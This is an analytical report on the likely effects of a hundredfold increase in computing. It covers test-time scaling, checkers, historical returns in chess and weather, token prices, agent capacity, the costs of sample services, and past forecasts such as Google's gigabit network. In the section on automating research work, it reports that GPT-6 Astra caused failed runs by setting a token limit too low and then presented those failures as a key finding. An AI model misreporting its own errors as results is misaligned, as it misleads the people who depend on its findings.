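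- Longer reasoning: the model writes more intermediate steps before it answers.
- Repeated attempts: the model starts from scratch many times, and a person or program picks one of the answers.
- Search: the model tries several possible next steps, and a checker decides which of them to continue from.
- Teams of agents: many copies of the model work at the same time and exchange results.

A chain of reasoning 100 times as long can require more than 100 times as much computing, unlike 100 separate attempts, because its KV cache keeps growing.

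### The formula for repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | Chance over 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
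| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |

Extra attempts help most in the middle of this range. If each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, 100 attempts raise the overall chance to only about 1 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the first five attempts provide nearly all the benefit. A better model can replace many attempts, since raising the chance per attempt from 0.1 to 1 percent cuts the number needed by a factor of ten.

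### Attempts that fail together

The formula uses the chance of success on a single problem, but a benchmark score is an average over many. Suppose a model solves 1 percent of the problems on a test. If it has a 1 percent chance on each problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63 percent of the test. If it always solves the same 1 percent of problems and never the others, 100 attempts at each will still solve only 1 percent.

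Real tests fall somewhere in between. Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, gave agents consulting, banking and legal tasks. The agents completed less than 25 percent on the first try and 40 percent within eight attempts, according to Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*. If each attempt had an independent 25 percent chance of success on every task, they would have completed about 90 percent within eight attempts. They fell short of that probably because some tasks were easy for them and many were almost impossible. Forecasters therefore need scores for several attempts as well as for the first.

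Attempts at the same problem can also be too similar. Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which players choose a deck before they start, from 32 basic types. When the models were supposed to be exploring, each used one type in at least half of its games, and one model used the same type every time. Newer models did not clearly explore more. A hundred copies of such a model would mostly test the same strategy.

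### Recognizing the right answer

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model missed 186 problems when it gave only its most likely answer. When it made sixteen attempts at each, at least one was correct for 147 of them, or 79 percent. But picking out the correct answer was much harder than producing it. A selection method that used a trained checking model closed only 29 percent of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection on one set of hard problems, and 13 percent on another.

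Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, can become less accurate with more attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, with the rest spread across many other answers. A vote among 100 attempts is right only about 11 percent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost always wrong.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists a few areas that have dependable checkers. A programmer can run code against tests, a proof assistant can check a formal proof, and a numerical answer can be compared with a known solution. Tests can still miss errors in code, and most other work has no dependable checker.

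When correct answers are rare, even a checker with a small error rate can accept more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about one correct answer and five wrong ones. An accepted answer has only a 17 percent chance of being correct, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepted only 0.1 percent of the wrong answers, the chance would be 91 percent.

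Some of the extra computing should therefore go to checking solutions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the best number of solutions to generate grew in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.39. By those figures, someone with 100 times the computing should generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about six times as many checks on each.

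Checking helps even more when it can catch mistakes partway through, which is the idea behind search. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, and making five attempts raises the chance of success to 3 percent. If a reliable checker tests each step and the model can try each one up to five times, the chance rises to 90 percent. Apart from the checking, this takes no more computing than five complete attempts.

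### Returns to longer reasoning

Longer reasoning has clearly helped models that learned to use it, such as o1 and o3, but just making a model write more has limits. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which software blocks the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the model reconsiders. Accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, and this trend continued to some extent when the software blocked two, four or six stops.

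However, models start to repeat themselves and become less accurate when their reasoning exceeds a certain length, according to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026). The paper cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues, which found that models lengthened their reasoning mainly by revising what they had already written. A model that has misunderstood the question may keep revising the same mistaken solution, whereas a fresh attempt might start differently.

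*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reviews studies in which very long chains of reasoning did worse than parallel attempts with the same total computing. One of those studies tested agents in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, and raising the reasoning effort improved accuracy in only 15.

Combining the two approaches can work better than using either alone. In *HeavySkill* (2026), each model made several attempts in parallel, then considered all of them before writing a final answer. On science and mathematics tests, this beat the average single attempt for every model. But it used several times as much computing, so the result does not show that this was the best use of the extra computing.

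Models are also poor at deciding where extra reasoning is worthwhile. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models had to divide one reasoning budget among a set of exam questions. They mostly worked through the questions in order, used less and less of the budget on later ones, and gave little weight to how many points each was worth. Instructions to plan led them to cover more questions, but not to favor those worth more points.

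Matching the number of attempts to each question's difficulty could save a great deal of computing. If 90 percent of questions need one attempt and the rest need 100, a system that could identify the hard questions in advance would average about 11 attempts per question, instead of giving every question 100.

Prices give a rough idea of how much recent models gain from more computing per problem. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 tests of two OpenAI models. On ARC-AGI-2, one of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 85.8 percent at $0.13 per task, and the larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent at $0.50. Paying almost four times as much cut failures by 70 percent, though part of the gain came from using a different model.

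The software around a model can matter more than the budget. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 100 percent for $4,100 when it used an adapter for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3 percent for $24,200 with the standard software.

### Chess, weather and oil

The record of what extra computing achieves is much longer outside language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers five fields, with some data going back to the 1950s. The 100× column doubles the paper's estimates for 10×.

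| Field | Gain from 10× | Gain from 100× | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 484 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 492 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 0.66 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding (scored out of 100) | 6.7 points | 13.4 points | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points | 86 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

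In every field, each tenfold increase in computing improved results by about the same amount, so steady improvement required exponential growth in computing. The gains could still be large. A program with a 484-point lead in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, has an expected score of about 94 percent against the weaker program. Weather forecasts improved more slowly. The US weather agency's computing power grew by an average of 48 percent a year, or roughly 50-million-fold over the 45 years to 2017. In that time, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit.

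The structure of these problems explains much of the pattern. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. A hundredfold increase in computing therefore extends the search by only one more move for each side. In weather models, doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the computing, so a hundredfold increase makes the grid about 4.6 times finer. The leading European model, which had a 9-kilometer grid in 2016, could then use a grid of about 2 kilometers.

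It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from computing alone, because the programs improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues attribute only 12 percent of the variation in chess performance to other factors. But they cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 processor, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him, was a supercomputer. Deep Blue's developers provide better evidence for the effect of computing, since they expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in the machine's speed.

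The protein and drilling figures are much less reliable. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures from only five. For oil, they planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. A success rate that starts above 14 percent also cannot rise by 86 percentage points. When they instead fitted a percentage increase to BP's data, a hundredfold increase in computing multiplied the success rate by only about 1.7, for example from 40 to 66 percent.

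### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI used a team of agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the credit is disputed because OpenAI started after hearing rumors about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge on a related problem.

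OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents and that the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, an average of 13 million each, or 41 per second. At that speed, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to write them all.

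OpenAI told reporters the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The developer and blogger Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model, so its actual cost could be quite different.

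The agents did not simply make 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI took several steps to keep them from all following the same path and to use what they found:

1. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
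3. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.
4. After the agents found a proof, GPT-6 Astra translated it into the language of the proof checker Lean and verified it in 17 hours.

The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 176 times as many agent-hours as the Euler one, but the comparison does not show what a hundredfold increase in computing would achieve. Navier–Stokes was a harder problem, its agents could build on the Euler solution, and OpenAI switched them to an improved version of the model partway through. Nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

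The token count for the successful run also excludes the computing used on failed attempts. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI reported solving only one of those, the Euler problem. An estimate of the expected computing needed for such a discovery should include the tokens used on all the problems the agents tried.

Large teams of agents can also build software, which can be checked largely by running it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. If 1,000 agents ran the whole time, that was about 22 agent-years. An operating system that starts on a laptop has passed a real test, but it may still be insecure or hard to maintain.

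### Work that is hard to check

Results are much weaker on ordinary research work, where quality is partly a matter of judgment. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of ability.

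The models often relied on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. If a model cannot recognize better work, having it choose among 100 of its own drafts may add little.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average in an earlier round, published in October. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Repeating the experiment 100 times with the same limit would only have made the false finding look more certain.

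The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI removed one basic task, making simple charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. There is little reason to use 100 times as much computing on a task like that.

A measurable goal does not guarantee success either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents could measure their progress by running experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their best method produced 15 percent of the improvement that the human researchers' method did. Any one attempt may have had too low a chance of finding a comparable idea.

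When people have to check the results, cheaper computing saves little. Suppose each attempt costs $1 in computing and takes an expert half an hour to judge, at $100 an hour. A hundred attempts cost $100 in computing and $5,000 in expert time. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the total would fall from $5,100 to $5,001, about 2 percent.

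## Working out which services a hundredfold increase makes possible

A hundredfold increase in computing can make a service cheaper or make it available to more people. If companies get the increase by buying more chips, they can serve 100 times as many users at the same price. The price falls only when each dollar buys more useful work. A forecaster can check a proposed service in five steps:

1. List what one user needs: tokens read and written per second, response time, memory, storage and upload speed.
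2. Price each item at today's rates.
3. Divide the computing costs by 100 and leave the other costs as they are.
4. Compare the new total with what people already pay for something similar.
5. Look for anything that would still stop the service, such as a slow link, too little memory or a model that makes too many mistakes.

### How fast token prices have fallen

| What the price buys | Fall per year | Years to a hundredth |
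|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on hard science questions, 2023 to 2024 | 40× | 1.2 |
| A fixed level of ability, year to September 2026 | 13× | 1.8 |
| A fixed benchmark score, 2024 to 2025 | 5× to 10× | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| A token from a budget model, since 2020 | 1.9× | 7.3 |
| A token from a flagship model, since 2020 | no clear trend | unknown |

In Epoch AI's data, which run to early 2025, the price of a fixed level of ability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 outperformed it on PhD-level science questions at $0.12 per million tokens, about 310 times less. The fitted trend for that level of performance is a 40-fold fall in price each year.

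The 900× figure appears to be extrapolated from only seven months of 2024, when the price of matching GPT-4o on the same questions fell about 60×, from $7.50 to $0.12. The fall would reach 900× only if that pace held for a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. The estimate uses the price of complete benchmark runs instead of single tokens, so it includes the extra tokens that reasoning models write. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. A service that a weak model can already handle will therefore get cheaper slowly.

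The price of a token, without adjusting for the model's ability, has fallen even more slowly. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that it halves every 1.1 years for budget models and shows almost no trend for flagships. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in April 2026, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Its successor in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40.

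Much of the saving comes from switching to a smaller model once one is good enough. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released eleven weeks later at a fifth of the price. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks. But on a test of recalling details from long texts, it scored 41.3 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for GPT-5.5, which is a serious weakness for an agent that has to work from a long record.

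Users may also spend their savings on more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord expects this burden to persist, arguing that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers, so users pay for the extra tokens every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given ability still falls fast. Both can be right, because a service that needs only last year's ability gets cheaper quickly even if one that always needs the best model does not.

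Some prices have gone up. In mid-2026, DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million tokens for text already in its V4 Flash model's cache, according to its *Models & Pricing*. By August it was charging $0.007, and twice that at peak hours. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash in January 2027.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second. Dividing this by the minimum acceptable speed of 35 tokens per second for each agent gives the number of agents that could write at once. The last column uses a world population of 8.3 billion.

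| Length of prompt | Agents at the end of 2025 | With 100× the capacity | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 570 million | 57 billion | 7 per person |
| 25,000 tokens | 170 million | 17 billion | 2 per person |
| 128,000 tokens | 14 million | 1.4 billion | 1 for every 6 people |

A hundredfold increase would give everyone several agents if prompts were short, but most people would still have to share agents with the long prompts typical of serious programming work. Capacity will have grown a hundredfold by late 2029 if it grows 3.4× a year, or by the end of 2030 if it grows 2.5× a year.

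The long-prompt figure is probably too low. Epoch AI modeled each request as a single exchange, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 they write. A real agent keeps most of that text in its cache. Reading the caches then becomes the main limit:

1. At 35 tokens per second, a rack has 29 milliseconds for each token, of which fixed delays take 5.
2. In the other 24 milliseconds, it can read about 4 terabytes at realistic efficiency.
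3. That covers the model's weights and the caches of about 800 agents, at 4.5 gigabytes each.
4. The 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could therefore run almost 40 million agents.

A hundredfold increase in memory and bandwidth would raise this to nearly 4 billion, or almost one for every two people. The calculation leaves out the work of processing new text, which would lower the number, and speculative decoding, which would raise it.

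Agents also spend much of their time waiting for programs to run or for people to reply. If each agent generates text only a quarter of the time, the same chips can serve up to four times as many. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. If users insist on a larger model that needs ten times as much computing and memory traffic per token, the chips can serve only a tenth as many agents.

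### Four services at 2026 prices

| Service | Price in 2026 | A hundredth of that | What runs short first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent, one day | $266 | $2.66 | Memory bandwidth |
| Assistant that watches video, one day | $10 | $0.10 | Memory for recall |
| 100 research agents, one week | $186,000 | $1,860 | Expert time for checking |
| Generated video, one hour | $365 | $3.65 | Computing power |

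### A personal agent that runs all day

An agent that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million a day. Suppose that it reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and finds 80 percent of them in its cache, as Epoch AI assumed for coding work. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. With the tokens in millions, a day costs:

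15.1 × $8 + 60.5 × $0.40 + 3.02 × $40 ≈ $266

This excludes OpenAI's extra charge for storing text in the cache. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $254 a day at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $67. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would cost 28 yuan, or about $4, at the off-peak prices that TechNode (2026) reported, and twice as much at peak hours.

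Some Apple engineers may spend $300 a day, which would already cover this. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees averaged 1 million output tokens a day in one month, about a third as many.

At a hundredth of the price, the Astra agent would cost $80 a month, between the $20 and $200 that OpenAI charges for its main subscriptions. Most people have no use for 3 million tokens a day, and an agent that wrote a tenth as much would cost $8 a month, cheap enough for a mass market in rich countries.

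For voice, OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for live conversation and $0.02 a minute while the model stands by. A user who talked for one hour and left it on standby for the other 23 would pay $30.60 a day, $27.60 of it for standby. At a hundredth of these prices, the total would be about 31 cents a day.

The main hardware limit is memory, and faster arithmetic would not ease it. If everyone in the world had an agent with 128,000 tokens in its cache, the caches alone would take up 37 exabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about 47 times the amount in all the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025.

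### An assistant that watches and remembers

A camera in a pair of glasses could send video to an assistant all day at 1 megabit per second. The median US home line can upload 68 megabits per second, which is more than enough. The camera would send about 4 terabytes a year. Hard disks for that much video cost roughly $80 before the 2026 shortage and about $160 by September.

Google charges $0.002 a minute for live video input to one of its small models and $0.005 a minute for audio, or about $10 for a full day of both. The video is coarse at that price. It works out to about 33 tokens per second, while Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* gives 258 tokens per second for standard video at one frame a second. At the same price per token, standard video would cost about $22 a day without the audio.

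Storage prices will not fall a hundredfold along with computing prices, because hard disk capacity is growing slowly. If the assistant's computing cost fell from $10 a day to 10 cents, the disks would still cost about 44 cents a day at September prices, so the total would fall to about a twentieth of what it was.

Recalling the video is much harder than storing it. Each second of video takes 258 tokens, so a model that can read a million tokens at once, a common maximum in 2026, can hold only 65 minutes. One day of video is 22 million tokens. Google usually charges $1 per million tokens per hour to keep text in a small model's cache, so holding a single day of video there would cost about $535 a day. Even at a hundredth of the price, holding that one day of video would cost more than $5 a day.

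A practical assistant would therefore keep written notes, search them when the user asks a question, and go back to the stored video only for details. Notes of 100 words a minute come to about 0.3 gigabytes a year. OpenAI stores the first gigabyte of searchable files for free and charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day after that. This makes a basic version affordable without a hundredfold increase, but the assistant would not recall anything it had left out of its notes.

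The network could become a problem if the service were popular. A billion users would upload about 4 zettabytes a year, while the world's mobile networks carried 1.5 zettabytes in 2025. Mobile networks would need several times their present capacity unless the glasses stored most of their video until they reached a home connection, or sent only the interesting parts.

### A hired team of research agents

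A team of 100 agents, each working like the personal agent above, would cost about $186,000 a week at Astra's prices and $1,860 at a hundredth of that. At the lower price, a small company or a university department could use such a team for most of its projects. The tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $52,000 at a hundredth of Astra's current price.

For many single tasks, price is no longer the obstacle. Redwood Research estimated that for tasks of the length that leading models complete successfully half the time, computing costs about 3 percent as much as human labor. If a person would charge $1,000, the model costs about $30. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would lower that to 30 cents, but the extra $29.70 saved is small compared with the $970 the customer already saves by using the model.

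A hundredfold fall helps more when the customer wants many agents or many attempts, but the customer then needs a way to tell which results are right. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects. That was more than double the previous version's 17.9 percent, but most projects still fell short. If a larger job consisted of five such projects, each with an independent 41 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 1 percent of the time.

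Cheaper computing does not necessarily produce results sooner either. Anthropic's fast mode makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, but even at the top speed the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run would have taken about 35 hours. The cheapest rates can also be too slow for agents. OpenAI takes 40 percent off requests that can wait up to eight hours, but an agent that had to complete 100 steps in sequence could take a month if each step waited that long.

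### Generated video and interactive worlds

Google charges about $0.10 for each second of generated video at 720p, a modest resolution. The model generates 5,792 tokens per second of video, about 165 times as many as the personal agent. An hour costs $365 and would cost $3.65 at a hundredth of the price. Many people would pay that for a film made to their specification. Someone who watched an hour a day would spend about $110 a month, so the price would have to fall another tenfold to replace ordinary television.

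Interactive worlds are harder because the picture has to respond to the user. In early 2026 Google released Project Genie, a research prototype that generates a world in real time as the user moves through it. According to Gizmodo, access came with a $250-a-month subscription, and each session lasted only a minute.

Generating images and video mainly requires computing power. Many generators use diffusion, which produces a whole picture at once and then refines it step by step. Ma and Patterson found that, unlike longer texts or larger models, diffusion increases only the demand for computing power.

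Response time sets a separate limit. At 24 frames a second, the system has 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. A round trip through fiber to a data center 4,000 kilometers away takes about 40 milliseconds, so a distant data center would always respond noticeably late. The operator would have to put chips near its users, where the chips might sit idle at night, instead of wherever electricity is cheapest.

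A world also has to stay consistent. If a user leaves a room and comes back, the furniture should not have moved. At the token rate of Google's video model, an hour of video is 21 million tokens, far more than current models can process at once. Longer sessions will probably need a more compact record of the world, and then memory could become a limit here too.

### What stays scarce when computing is cheap

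Suleyman expects the growth in computing to turn chatbots into teams of AI workers that write code for months-long projects, negotiate contracts and manage logistics, which he calls "cognitive abundance". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He asked readers to imagine a million AI coworkers with the skills of a junior employee. Running them would take about 7 percent of the long-prompt capacity of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025.

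Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold increase by the end of 2028 is for effective compute, so it does not mean a thousand times as many agents. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5× to 3.4× a year and models stay the same size, the number of agents it can run would grow about 12× to 28× between his April 2026 article and the end of 2028.

Several things that services depend on, including people's attention, will not grow with computing. The personal agent's 3 million tokens a day are about 2.3 million words. A person reading for eight hours at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would get through 5 percent of them. Most of the output is therefore useful only if software can act on it without a person reading it.

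Physical work also takes time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in laboratories and clinical trials. If AI did the rest instantly, the drug would still take eight years. Robots may eventually speed up some of the physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a set of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. But companies would still have to build the robots, and cells and patients would not respond any faster.

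The law may restrict some services even if they are cheap and reliable. Several US states forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees, which is a serious problem for glasses that record all day. In most countries, only licensed professionals may prescribe medicines. Governments can change such rules, but usually more slowly than prices fall.

These limits matter least for generated video and games, where the user can judge the result at once and a mistake does little harm. Demand for them is still limited, because each person can watch or play for at most 24 hours a day.

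### Kokotajlo's trillionfold thought experiment

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned from a much larger increase in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). An OOM is an order of magnitude, so 12 of them make a trillion. He imagined that in 2016 all computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asked what people could have built by 2020 with the ideas of the time. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A similar project could now use 10^35. Kokotajlo proposed five:

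- *OmegaStar*, a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of games as well as text and video.
- *Amp(GPT-7)*, a language model with 10^17 weights, whose copies split up large tasks like the staff of an office.
- *Crystal Nights*, a simulated planet where creatures evolve in conditions that favor intelligence.
- *Skunkworks*, engineering software that tests designs in very detailed simulations and evolves better ones.
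- *Neuromorph*, a search through many versions of a simulated brain for one that learns.

He roughly estimated how much computing each project would use. In Skunkworks, each simulation uses a million times as much computing as usual, and the software tries 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations, so the total is a trillion times the computing of one ordinary simulation. In Neuromorph, running one brain for a simulated year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains use up the whole 10^35 FLOP.

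Kokotajlo then asked how likely this world would have been to have transformative AI by the end of 2020, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His answer was 90 percent. The answer mattered because Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines starts from the amount of training compute that such AI would need with current methods. Cotra's median estimate was about 10^35 FLOP, which corresponds to an answer of 50 percent. By Kokotajlo's estimate, someone who answered 80 percent should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

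The exercise turns a vague disagreement about whether more computing is enough into a question with a numerical answer. But it removes every hardware limit at once, unlike real growth, and it barely accounts for data. GPT-7 would need 10^17 pieces of training data, about 200 times the number of text tokens on the indexed web, although Kokotajlo also counted video and audio. Crystal Nights would exceed the computing budget unless it were a million times as efficient as evolution, which Cotra estimated would take about 10^41 FLOP to repeat.

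We also can't infer much about the next hundredfold increase from Kokotajlo's 90 percent. A training run 100 times as large as Grok 4's would use 5×10^28 FLOP, two million times less than 10^35. The method still works at the smaller scale. With 100 times the computing, Skunkworks could use ten times as much for each simulation and try ten times as many designs. Using ten times the computing would make a three-dimensional simulation only about twice as fine. Engineers would find better designs if their simulations already match reality, but if the simulations leave out something important, they would mostly find more designs that fail when built.

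## Testing hundredfold predictions against the record

People often predict hundredfold increases but rarely check whether they happened. In 2010, Google promised one in home internet speeds, and a few years later more than a thousand experts described how people would use such speeds. Enough time has passed to check both predictions. Most of the recent claims about AI can't be fully checked until 2028 or later, but each implies an annual growth rate that forecasters can compare with the measured rate.

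### Google's gigabit network

Google's *Think big with a gig* (2010) announced an experimental fiber network that would bring 1 gigabit per second to homes, more than 100 times the speed most Americans could get. The company planned to serve 50,000 to 500,000 people. By December, Google (2010) had also announced a trial network for 850 homes at Stanford.

Google kept its promise on speed, and GFiber now sells home connections eight times as fast as promised. But the factor of 100 compared the best connection in a few places with the typical connection everywhere else, and typical speeds have grown much more slowly. Google's comparison implies that most Americans had no more than 10 megabits per second in 2010. The median download speed in early 2026 was 316 megabits per second, about 32 times that, which is growth of 24 percent a year. If the median keeps growing at the recent rate of 15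 percent a year, it will reach a gigabit per second in about 2034, 24 years after the announcement.

Google's post also listed uses for the new speed. One was downloading a high-definition film in under five minutes. For a 5-gigabyte film, that requires 133 megabits per second. The median US line can already download such a film in about two minutes, though most people now stream films instead. The other examples were a rural clinic streaming 3D medical images to a specialist and students watching a lecture in live 3D. Remote consultations and online lectures both became common, but mostly as 2D video, which needs only a few megabits per second.

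### The services Pew's experts expected

Pew Research Center's *Killer Apps in the Gigabit Age* asked experts whether large increases in US bandwidth would lead to distinctive and compelling new applications by 2025. Of the 1,464 who answered, 86 percent said yes (Elon University, *New Elon-Pew study predicts "killer apps" of the future*, 2014). They were volunteers, not a random sample, and many built or studied the technology for a living. Lee Rainie, who directed the project, said technologists were "way ahead of current reality" (Broadband Breakfast, *Cloud Immigrants, 3D Telepresence and Immersive Reality Chart New Era for Education*, 2014).

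| Service the experts expected | Status by 2025 | Approximate speed needed (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike telepresence | Rare in homes, though ordinary video calls became routine | 18 |
| Virtual reality | On sale, with a small market | 4 to 40 |
| Holographic displays | Not in ordinary homes | Unknown |
| Remote consultations and health monitoring | Common | Less than 1 to a few |
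| Remote surgery | Rare | Depends on the hospital's line, not the home's |
| Recording one's whole life on video | Possible, but few people do it | 1 |
| Office and creative software run from the cloud | Common | A few, for most uses |

The telepresence and health figures come from commsthought's *Killer Gigabit Apps* (2015), a blog post arguing that almost none of the proposed applications needed close to a gigabit. The telepresence figure is for a professional system with several screens and six people at each end. The post based its virtual reality estimate on a 4K television, which needs 16 megabits per second. A prototype headset had about a quarter as many pixels, which suggests 4 megabits per second. Meta's Quest 3 headset (2023) has slightly more pixels than a 4K television, so the same method gives about 18 megabits per second, or under 40 if the frame rate doubles.

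Lack of speed therefore doesn't explain why these services are missing. Every known home requirement in the table is less than an eighth of the median US download speed. Headsets are still bulky, a wall of screens is expensive, and few people want to film their entire day. A gigabit line does make large downloads faster, but they aren't a new service. A 100-gigabyte video game takes about 13 minutes to download at a gigabit and 42 minutes at the median speed.

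Some of the experts predicted this. David Clark of MIT expected video to remain the main source of demand and doubted that new applications would depend on extra bandwidth, except perhaps on mobile networks. Glenn Edens of the research company PARC said new applications would appear even if bandwidth stopped growing. The most important new service of the period was arguably the AI chatbot, which appeared in 2022 and needs very little bandwidth.

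Joel Halpern, an engineer at Ericsson, declined to name any applications but thought that bandwidth, computing and storage would all inevitably grow by several orders of magnitude. He was right about AI training compute, which grew 4.1× a year, or several million-fold between 2014 and 2025. But Seagate's largest hard disk only went from 8 to 36 terabytes, and the median home connection speed had grown less than a hundredfold since 2010.

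### Lohn and Musser's forecast of a slowdown

Other forecasters predicted that rapid growth would end. In its 2018 paper *AI and Compute*, OpenAI had reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a paper of the same name that this trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already.

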